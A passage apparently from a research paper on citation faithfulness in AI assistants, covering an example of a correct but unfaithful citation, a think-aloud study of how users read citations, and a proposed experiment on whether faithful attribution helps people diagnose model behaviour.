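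The same citation can mislead someone trying to find out why the model gave an answer. Suppose the assistant says that the Moon is 2,159 kilometres across and cites passage 3, which contains that error, but the model also learned the error in training and would have given the same figure without any passages. The citation is then correct but unfaithful. A reader can still see that the figure is in doubt by comparing passage 3 with passage 1, but if an engineer deletes passage 3 to fix the problem, the assistant will still give the wrong diameter.

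Many users assume that a citation shows where an answer came from. Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues treated ChatGPT's responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Two of them based this on the presence of sources, and one said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". The three participants who firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain its own answers all knew a lot about language models.

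None of these studies tested whether faithful attribution helps people diagnose a model. An experiment could give some participants faithful attributions and others correct but unfaithful citations, then ask both groups to predict how the model would answer without the cited passage. The group with faithful attributions should make better predictions. We would expect little difference in how well the groups judged whether the original answer was true, except where the model had misread its source and the faithful attribution pointed to the misread sentence.
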